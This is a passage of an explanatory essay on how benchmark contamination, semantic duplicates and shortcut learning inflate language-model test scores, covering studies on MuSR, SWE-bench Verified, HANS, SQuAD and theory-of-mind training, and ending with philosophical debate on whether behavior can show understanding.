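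cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

High similarity doesn't prove duplication, since only 60–85% of programming pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. So for each test item, the researchers took the 100 closest matches in each of five training datasets and had one of Google's Gemini models judge whether each one was a duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs the first had accepted. The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

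Spiesberger and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds, since they searched only a sample of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. In their hand-labeled sample, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. But false matches bias the figures upward. A test item counts as contaminated if the judge accepts any one of its matches, so if the judge wrongly accepted just 1% of pairs, 63% of items (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) would get a false match among 100 candidates. The recheck should have removed many such mistakes. The MBPP result holds in any case, because the single closest match was already a duplicate for about 90% of the exercises. For CodeForces that figure was 28.4%, so the true share could be lower or higher than 76%.

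The type of duplicate also matters. Near-verbatim copies and paraphrases in the same language made up only about a quarter of the confirmed CodeForces pairs. Another 63.2% had different problem statements that the same algorithm solves, so training on one problem could arguably count as practice for the other.

The researchers then ran the filters from several model releases on the confirmed pairs. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs or 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which may have removed the pairs that string matching catches most easily before the search began.

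That filtering also left word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The model's reported ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in an earlier stage of training, where the researchers found no duplicates, and then to 32.9% after reinforcement learning. They attribute the first rise to better reasoning and think the second was probably due to the leaked puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

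Checking whether training and test items are similar in meaning is practical when the training set is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million pairs, and assesses meaning in addition to the usual string matching. A pretraining corpus with billions of documents has too many pairs to compare them all, so a search there depends on embeddings to pick the candidates.

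### Training on half a benchmark

A duplicate in the training data may have had no effect on the score. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues added duplicates on purpose. Their benchmarks included MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. A program built every mystery from a logic tree, a hierarchy of facts that establish each suspect's means, motive and opportunity.

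They split the mysteries into a "seen" and an "unseen" half. For each mystery in the seen half, they made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree. In some versions they also changed the facts about the innocent suspect without changing the answer. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on these stories, together with step-by-step solutions by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original mysteries from both halves. They used TrueDetective, another collection of detective puzzles, as a control benchmark.

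| Olmo 3 fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies of the seen half | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New stories from the same trees | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| New stories, innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| Closest texts in Olmo 3's own fine-tuning data | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |

Accuracy rose by 20 to 22 points on both the seen and unseen halves, whereas memorizing the answers would have raised it only on the seen half. Accuracy on TrueDetective hardly changed. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that a model improves on unseen items from one benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

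The bottom row is the most important control, because almost any extra training on stories and clues might help a model with murder mysteries. Training on the closest texts that were not duplicates raised accuracy by 2.6 points, which is within the noise, so a similar topic was not enough to produce the 20-point gain from duplicates. If those texts had also raised accuracy by 20 points, the gain would have come from the topic, and finding duplicates in a corpus would mean little.

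But this control leaves out many kinds of training material that are closer to the test items without duplicating them. The closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to the MuSR mysteries, and manual review found nothing resembling a MuSR problem among them. The training set held no deliberate duplicates of the mysteries in the unseen half, but it did hold other mysteries made by the same program. Practice on the same type of problem raised the score on the unseen half, whether or not anything in the training set duplicated a test item.

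The quality of the training solutions also mattered. In a shorter training run on new stories from the same trees, Olmo 3 reached 86.8% with solutions by Opus 4.5 and 82.4% with solutions by a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini.

### Does the gain really stop at the benchmark?

The evidence that scores rise on unseen items is stronger than the evidence that the gains don't transfer. Olmo 3 started at 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%. A test that hard may require so many other skills that a real improvement in weighing clues doesn't raise the score. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids.

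HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, was a more suitable control for MBPP, and the gain did transfer to it. Training on semantic duplicates of half of MBPP raised accuracy on the unseen half from 46.4% to 53.6%, and on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact copies had an effect closer to memorization. Accuracy rose by 16.6 points on the seen half of MBPP and by 2.4 points on the unseen half, and it fell on HumanEval.

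ZebraLogic didn't fit the pattern well either. Fine-tuning on exact copies raised accuracy on its unseen half by 6.5 points, but semantic duplicates didn't help, and one combination of rewordings lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Fine-tuning on the closest other texts lowered it from 36.9% to 22.9%, so the fine-tuning itself hurt performance there. Many of the "unseen" puzzles had also been in Olmo 3's training data from the start. MuSR is therefore the only clear case of shallow generalization in the study, and its control could hardly have shown transfer.

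*GDPevo* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for whether AI agents learn from experience at business tasks, addresses the same difficulty. An agent may improve by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, but when training and test have nothing in common, a lack of improvement doesn't show whether the agent can learn. The benchmark therefore spreads the necessary rules over five training tasks, recombines them in five test tasks, and specifies in advance which knowledge should carry over. A control of this kind would make the claim about MuSR much stronger. Spiesberger and colleagues themselves recommend control benchmarks on which the model scores well above chance.

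### A realistic dose

In the split-half experiment, every training example was a murder mystery. To find a more natural proportion of duplicates, the researchers used the MBPP search, where 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates. Multiplying 40% by 0.1% gives 0.0004, or 4 duplicates of any given test item in every 10,000 training examples.

They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and again with 500 of these replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 seen mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the accuracies on unseen mysteries were:

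| Model | Without duplicates | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

These gains of 10 to 11 points are large for such a small change, but the share of duplicates may not be typical. The researchers based it on MBPP, whose elementary exercises recur all over the web, but they found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Because they duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. The result for Olmo 3 is less solid than the other two. Its two versions scored the same after five passes, and about half of the later gap arose because the score of the version without duplicates fell. The experiment shows that a small share of duplicates can inflate a score, but not how inflated published scores are.

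Smaller models may benefit less from duplicates. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that scores also rose for models of up to 344 million parameters pretrained on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test, but attributes this to superficial memorization rather than generalization.

### Contamination or practice?

Training on 125 mysteries and testing on 125 others from the same source is standard procedure in machine learning. The rise on the unseen half is what training is supposed to produce, and it shows that the model now solves about 87% of mysteries of this kind.

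The 87% is misleading as a measure of reasoning in general. MuSR is meant to test reasoning over long stories, so a reader who doesn't know about the practice will assume that a model scoring 87% reasons better than one scoring 66%. That comparison is unfair, like comparing two students when only one has worked through past papers. Spiesberger and colleagues mention related work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who call such practice "training on the test task".

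Some developers would reply that generalizing to unfamiliar tasks is no longer the goal, and that a model trained on every common task is useful however it works. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this objection as valid, but ask that anyone who holds this view say so openly. They also warn against using their results to debunk language models, since they consider benchmark gains confounded rather than illusory. I think whether a gain counts as contamination depends on the claim being made. It is ordinary learning to someone who wants murder mysteries solved, but contamination to someone who wants to know how the model will do on a new kind of problem, even if no test item leaked.

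### Rewriting the test

A direct way to check for memorized answers is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model, and matched them to the originals in number of steps and size of answer. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

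Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families, while the best models of the time barely dropped. The models that dropped could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, as they would if they had memorized it, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model dropped a lot without assigning the text an especially high probability, and the Llemma models barely dropped although their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably not the full explanation. Another possible cause is that developers chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

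The MuSR experiment shows that a rewritten benchmark can fail to detect contamination. After fine-tuning on the altered stories, Olmo 3 scored 87.5% on the seen mysteries and 87.9% on the unseen ones. A researcher who treated the unseen half as a rewritten test would find no drop and might conclude that the model was uncontaminated. The more closely new questions resemble the old ones, the more practice on the old ones helps a model answer them. The best models' small drops on the new arithmetic problems are therefore good evidence against memorized answers but weak evidence against shallow generalization.

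Prompting a model with part of a question can miss contamination in a similar way. Wu and colleagues, who used this method on MATH-500, also tried it on AIME, an American mathematics contest. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems word for word but none of the 2025 problems, which is strong evidence that it had memorized text from the 2024 contest. But a model that had learned only from a semantic duplicate would not have seen the original wording, so it would pass this check.

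### When the last few points come from memory

Contamination has also changed how developers read a leading coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In each of its 500 tasks, a model receives a description of a problem in a real Python project, and hidden tests check the model's fix. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% between August 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI, which had curated the benchmark, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the score.

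OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers for 15 turns on each task, varying its prompts to draw out whatever they had stored. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task when given a short snippet of the task's description.

The benchmark also had faulty tests, which made stored knowledge more useful. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected any fix that didn't use a particular name, even though the task never mentioned that name. One task required a new parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A capable programmer who had never seen the project's later versions would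 probably fail this task.

As scores approach the ceiling, more of the remaining tasks are likely to be of this kind, so the latest gains are the most doubtful. OpenAI concluded that improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The evidence doesn't show how many points came from memory, or that the first 75% did. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, on which no model had reproduced a complete fix, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

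### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest reply to all of these doubts is a problem that no one had solved. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

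The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. A valid proof can prove the wrong statement, so the communities also confirmed that the theorem matched the expert-vetted version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further successful checks, including some on a version of only about 76,000 lines that appeared five days later.

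This rules out retrieval of a known answer, because Claude could not have stored a proof that nobody had written. A quirk of answer format or lenient scoring also could not have produced a proof that the checkers accept. Claude could still have drawn on stored results, and Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof includes a list of the published results that the proof uses. Human mathematicians also build on published results, and combining them to settle a question open for 167 years is very different from looking up the answer.

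The proof is much weaker evidence of how it was found, since Lean accepts a valid proof whatever its origin. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and moving to one that might let him combine two ideas, and that Claude made a key suggestion for the later part of the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasizes the months of expert guidance and judges that current AI could not have done it alone. The history of the project can't settle whether Marcus is right, because it doesn't show what Claude would have done without Alpöge. The achievement belongs to a mathematician and a model working together, so a claim about the model alone needs other evidence.

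How widely the ability extends is a separate question. In earlier results, AI may have solved only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. His argument answers the concern about selection well, but a success rate can't be estimated from one success.

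Measuring a success rate would require a list of open problems drawn up in advance, with failures counted as well as successes. But most problems on such a list would be less famous, and less famous problems are more likely to have a published solution that the list's compilers overlooked. Ruling out retrieval for these problems requires searching the literature for each one.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything that people can definitely test. Results in mathematics alone can't confirm that prediction for other fields. New proofs also don't rule out that models had already seen the answers to older benchmarks. A model that can solve an open problem may still have memorized the fix for a bug in SWE-bench Verified, and its score there would be the same whether it remembered the fix or worked it out.

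## Can a model pass a new test by an old shortcut?

A test question can be new to a model and still contain a feature that gives away the answer. If the same feature gave away answers in training, a model that relies on it will pass. The doubling trick on the paint questions is an invented example, but researchers have found many real ones.

### Stars, moons and rats

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases from across machine learning. One program detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

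As a small demonstration, they also trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted the shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

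Suppose the only OOD test had used stars and moons of random sizes. A model that counts pixels would fail it, but one that goes by location would get full marks as long as the stars were still in their usual corners.

A shortcut that fails on one OOD test can succeed on another. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that work on held-out items but fail on OOD tests, which, read literally, would mean that no shortcut could pass an OOD test. But they also explain that a model generalizes only if the features it selected are still present after the shift. A rule based on location works as long as the locations stay the same.

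Geirhos and colleagues draw their warning about human-like scores from animal psychology. In one experiment, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in the color of the walls, although rats see color poorly. They were actually smelling the paint, and when the researchers controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. People find it hard to imagine solving a problem in any way but their own, so they tend to assume that a human-like score implies a human-like method. Geirhos and colleagues therefore adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903, that a model shouldn't be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result well enough.

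This is a rule about the burden of proof. It is not evidence that a particular model used a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities. To find out which one a model relied on, researchers need cases where the shortcut and the ability lead to different answers.

### Judging an inference without the premise

Some of the best evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The SNLI and MNLI datasets label each pair by whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To create the pairs, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

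In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can know whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label. But it got 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

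The classifier had picked up the workers' habits. To contradict a premise, workers often wrote that nobody was there or that someone was sleeping. To write something that followed from the premise, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or a particular place with "outdoors". To write something that did neither, they often added a purpose, such as catching a stick. The example in the SNLI instructions did several of these things, which probably gave workers the idea.

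MNLI has one test set from the same kinds of text as its training set and another from different kinds. The classifier scored 53.9% on the first and 52.3% on the second, where always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. The shortcut worked almost as well on the out-of-distribution set because the hypotheses were produced in the same way, even though the premises differed in topic and style.

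Models that read both sentences could use the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. On the MNLI test with different kinds of text, one of the strongest models of the time scored 86.8% on the easy items and 64.4% on the hard ones. The model must have used the premise to some extent, since 64.4% is well above chance. The gap suggests it also relied on the cues, although the hard items may have been harder for other reasons too.

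*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could succeed without the premise even when language models wrote the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that different models' hypotheses share patterns. A model trained on one language model's data may therefore use the same shortcut when tested on another's. Researchers still train classifiers on hypotheses alone to check for this shortcut, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

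### A test on which the shortcut fails

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test around a shortcut they suspected models might use. They noticed that if every word of an MNLI hypothesis also appears in the premise, the hypothesis usually follows from the premise. This rule gave the right answer for 2,158 training examples and the wrong one for 261. About half of the exceptions had "not" or a similar word only in the premise, so a model could handle them with another shortcut.

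The HANS test targets three versions of the rule. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise implies any sentence made from its words. The subsequence rule requires the words to form an unbroken run in the premise, and the constituent rule requires them to form a complete grammatical unit.

One HANS item pairs the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" with the hypothesis "The lawyer danced."

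1. "The", "lawyer" and "danced" all appear in the premise, so by the lexical overlap rule the hypothesis follows.
2. They are also the last three words of the premise, in the same order, so by the subsequence rule it follows too.
3. In the grammar of the premise, the subject of "danced" is "the senator", and "near the lawyer" only adds where the senator was. The premise leaves open whether the lawyer danced, so the hypothesis does not follow.

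Half of the 30,000 items are like this one. In the other half the rules give the right answer, as when "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" implies "Tourists helped the lawyer". A model that always followed the rules would score 100% on that half and 0% on the first. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so the two halves need separate scores.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. All four were nearly perfect on items where the rules give the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% where the rules fail. Linguists got 97% on a sample of the items and crowd workers got 76%, so the test was difficult but fair.

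McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT failed on HANS because it couldn't analyze the grammar, since it had done well on other tasks that require telling subjects from objects. They think BERT had the information but that training on MNLI did little to encourage its use. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well.

The models could have achieved that improvement by memorizing the 30 templates behind the test, so the researchers withheld some templates from training. BERT handled some of the withheld templates but scored 0% on passive premises whose hypotheses did follow. The training data still included many passive premises whose hypotheses did not follow, so BERT may have replaced its old shortcut with a new one, rejecting every passive premise.

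These scores come from models far weaker than those of 2026, so they don't show what current models can do with a sentence about senators. The test's design is still useful because it makes the shortcut and the grammar lead to opposite answers.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Even a well-designed test can mislead if researchers run it on only one copy of a model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting parameters of the small classifier on top.

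| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap items where the rule fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Those that only swap subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |

An item in the bottom row might ask whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". Some copies got every such item wrong and others got most of them right, although their MNLI scores did not distinguish them. The 50 image classifiers that diverged on corrupted photographs had the same problem, but here we know which shortcut was involved. Later comparisons of the copies' internals, including *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), also support a division between copies that used syntax and copies that mostly ignored word order.

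On the lexical overlap items, the copies' scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, so the difference between two randomly chosen copies has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points. If a team trained one model with the usual method and one with a new method, an OOD gain of 17 points would be unremarkable even if the new method had no effect. Averaging ten copies of each would cut the standard deviation of the difference to about 5 points.

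### Do ordinary OOD tests catch shortcuts?

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that rely less on shortcuts score higher on OOD tests that were not designed to defeat a shortcut. They used ten question-answering models, five among the most downloaded on a popular model-sharing site and five they trained themselves. All ten had learned from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a stretch of text in an accompanying passage.

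Earlier research had identified several shortcuts for this task. The study used five:

- the answer shares words with the question;
- the answer shares rare keywords with the question;
- the answer stands close to words from the question;
- the answer is the first name of the right type, such as the first person in a "who" question;
- the answer has a particular length.

Suppose the passage is "Maria Lund ran the mill. Next door, Peter Holt founded the bakery" and the question is "Who founded the bakery?" Choosing the first person named gives the wrong answer, Maria Lund, but choosing the name closest to "founded the bakery" gives the right one, Peter Holt.

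To measure how much a model relies on a shortcut, the researchers used a method from Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*. For each question in SQuAD's validation set (held-out items from SQuAD itself), a program measures the relevant feature, such as how many words separate the answer from the nearest question word. A threshold then splits the questions into those where the shortcut works and those where it doesn't. If the model's accuracy is A₁ on the first group and A₂ on the second, its reliance is the relative drop,

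(A₁ − A₂) / A₁.

A model that gets 90% with the shortcut available and 81% without it has a relative drop of 10%. To allow for chance, the researchers repeatedly resampled both groups and reported only the part of the drop that variation between samples couldn't explain. Averaged over the five shortcuts, the ten models' drops ranged from 3.6% to 7.2%, so none of them depended on these shortcuts for most of its answers.

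The researchers then ranked the models from least to most reliant, and by their score on each dataset. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Ten models form 45 pairs. Without ties, τ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by 45. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In a separate experiment, they trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset in turn and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts.

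| Dataset | τ between test score and low reliance | Average drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ordinary test) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

The paper gives two different values for the TriviaQA correlation, 0.81 in its chart and 0.87 in a summary table. The ranks it publishes for the ten models yield 0.81.

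Scores on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were a much worse guide to which models relied least on shortcuts than scores on SQuAD's own held-out items. Ranking the ten models by NaturalQuestions score agreed with ranking them by shortcut reliance on 24 of the 45 pairs, little better than chance. A team that chose the model with the best score on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA would have picked one with an average drop of 4.7%, when another of the ten had an average drop of 3.6%.

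The advantage of the better OOD datasets is less certain. TriviaQA agreed with the reliance ranking on 40 pairs of models and the ordinary test agreed on 37, a small difference with only ten models. Stronger models also tend to score higher on all tests and rely less on shortcuts. That alone could explain much of the agreement, since the study didn't control for ordinary accuracy.

### How a shared shortcut raises the score

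The right-hand column of the table shows that the model learned some of the same shortcuts from every one of these datasets as it did from SQuAD, and learned them far more strongly from TriviaQA and SearchQA. This helps explain how an OOD test can reward a shortcut. If closeness to the question's words is a good guide to the answer in both the training set and the test set, a model can raise its OOD score by relying on closeness more.

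Mikula and colleagues found cases that fit this explanation. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD with a method meant to weaken a shortcut by making the model less confident on questions that the shortcut solves. When they used this method against the closeness shortcut, the score on NaturalQuestions rose by 7.5 points, and the average over three OOD datasets rose by 2.8. But the model's reliance on the shortcut also rose, by 1.1 points. Someone who saw only the OOD scores would have concluded that the method had worked as intended. The rise in reliance is too small to explain the whole gain on NaturalQuestions, so something else must have improved, but the result shows that OOD scores can rise while a model relies more on a shortcut. Another method reduced reliance the most on average but lowered OOD scores by 5.3 points.

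Shared shortcuts don't fully explain which datasets make good tests, though. TriviaQA gave the best ranking of the models, even though training on it strongly encouraged shortcuts. Training on NaturalQuestions encouraged them no more than training on SQuAD did, yet it gave the worst ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affects scores on those datasets, but they haven't tested this. Their method also covers only shortcuts that someone has already identified.

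### Training on the skill itself

Models trained on SQuAD and MNLI learned unintended shortcuts. In two 2025 studies, researchers trained models on exercises meant to teach a particular skill, then tested whether the skill carried over.

In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) studied grammatical constructions, patterns that carry a meaning of their own. In "He painted the fence white", the painting makes the fence white. "He ate the fish raw" has the same word order, but the eating didn't make the fish raw. The researchers generated thousands of inference exercises on eight constructions, including the fence type but not the fish type. They fine-tuned two small language models on these exercises and tested them on two handwritten sets. One tests whether a model can interpret the eight constructions.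 The other, called the distinction set, adds sentences that look like one construction but mean something else.

| Model | Interpretation, before and after | Distinction, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% → 66% | 33% → 39% |
| Mistral-8B | 49% → 63% | 36% → 37% |

Guessing gives 33%, and people score 90% on the first set and 83% on the second. Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models learned surface cues instead of the constructions' meanings. A check of their own training data supports this, because many of the exercises were trivial. Hypotheses that followed from the premise often repeated it almost word for word, and those that contradicted it often just contained a word with the opposite meaning. These cues closely resemble the shortcuts in MNLI.

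However, both models started at or near chance on the distinction set, so they may have lacked other skills it requires, and a real but partial improvement might not have appeared in their scores. The result is a good reason not to infer understanding from the gains of 9 and 14 points, but it doesn't show that the models learned nothing about meaning.

The other study had more room for improvement. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In a typical story, someone moves an object after another person has left the room, and the model has to answer where the absent person thinks it is. They trained on each of the seven possible combinations of three datasets and held out a fourth, OpenToM.

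Scores rose sharply on whatever the model had trained on. On FANToM, a set of conversations, accuracy went from 27.0% to between 91.0% and 93.0%. But on OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. With about 600 test questions, differences of that size could be due to chance. Training on FANToM didn't even help with another kind of question about FANToM conversations, in which the model must list everyone who knows a certain fact. The model trained on FANToM alone scored 40.9% on these questions, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model.

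One model did best on the questions that should have been hardest. A first-order question is about what Anna believes, a second-order one is about what Anna thinks Ben believes, and so on. After the model was trained on first- to third-order questions from HiToM, a dataset of stories generated from templates, its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 34.2% to 94.2%. That gain looked like impressive generalization, but the same model got only 73.3% on first-order questions, and its accuracy rose with each order. Training on fourth-order questions alone lowered first-order accuracy from 65.8% to 35.0%.

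A model that tracked beliefs step by step should do better on first-order questions than on fourth-order ones. This model did the reverse, so Sarangi and Salam think it exploited patterns in the templates that become more predictive at higher orders. They inferred this without identifying the patterns, but the result is hard to explain otherwise. If they had reported only the fourth-order score, the 60-point gain on harder, unseen questions would have looked like strong evidence of a general skill.

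### Shortcuts that people use too

Someone might object that many of these cues are good evidence. Cows usually stand on grass. A dog is an animal, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge, and they warn that deleting every easy example could keep a model from learning such facts. People use shortcuts too, so if using one ruled out understanding, people would not understand much either. They recognize objects faster when the objects are in their usual surroundings, and they sometimes misread sentences. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterward that Jerry had played the violin.

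I think the objection is right about using a cue, but not about following it against better evidence. According to Geirhos and colleagues, removing an object's usual context impairs people's recognition of it much less than a network's. Crowd workers who took the HANS test made many mistakes, but they were about as accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) as when it didn't (77%). Nearly all the models' mistakes were answers that the shortcut rules would give. A shortcut therefore counts against a claim of understanding if the claim covers questions that contain enough information to show that the shortcut fails, and the model follows it on those questions anyway.

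Questions without the shortcut may be harder for everyone, so a lower score on them isn't enough to establish that a model relies on the shortcut. Mikula and colleagues checked for this by measuring the same gap in human annotators. For answer length, most models' gaps were about as large as the human one, probably because it is hard to decide exactly where a long answer begins and ends. Answer length also produced the largest drops for all ten models in the 2025 study, so some of what that study counted as reliance probably came from harder questions. Its finding about NaturalQuestions doesn't depend on answer length, since the correlations with the other four shortcuts were also low, between 0.11 and 0.29.

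Tests give clearer evidence when the cue misleads, as with the cows and camels. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests models that learn to classify sounds from one or a few examples per category. The models were less accurate on its out-of-distribution tasks, and their accuracy fell further when the researchers made the background sounds suggest a wrong category more often. The milder test had understated how much the models relied on the background.

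A recipe model that doubles every quantity when the number of guests goes from four to eight is correct. If it also doubles them when the number goes from four to ten, it is ignoring a number in the question. That would be strong evidence that it doesn't understand proportion, but it wouldn't be evidence against the claim that it will get about 71% of further paint questions right.

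## Can behavior alone ever show understanding?

A wrong answer can be strong evidence against the claim that a model understands something, but philosophers disagree about whether right answers, however many and varied, could ever establish that it does. This matters for OOD tests because computer scientists have recently proved theorems in which good enough performance implies knowledge of how an environment works.

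### Competence as understanding

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. If the answer depended on how people commonly use the word "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which Turing considered absurd. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which.

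Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, but the philosopher Ned Block reads it as an influential behaviorist definition of intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a more general view. He held that if treating a system as having beliefs and goals is the best way to predict what it does over a wide range of situations, there is nothing more to having them. He also thought that comprehension builds up gradually from many smaller competences.

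On views like Dennett's, understanding consists of wide and flexible competence. If so, an OOD gain is direct evidence of understanding, though the test samples only a small part of that competence, much as ten exam questions sample a syllabus.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

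Block's example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous table. The computer scientist John McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956. The table holds every possible one-hour conversation in which one side sounds like an ordinary, sensible person. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and it repeats this each turn. It always has a sensible reply, although it only matches text.

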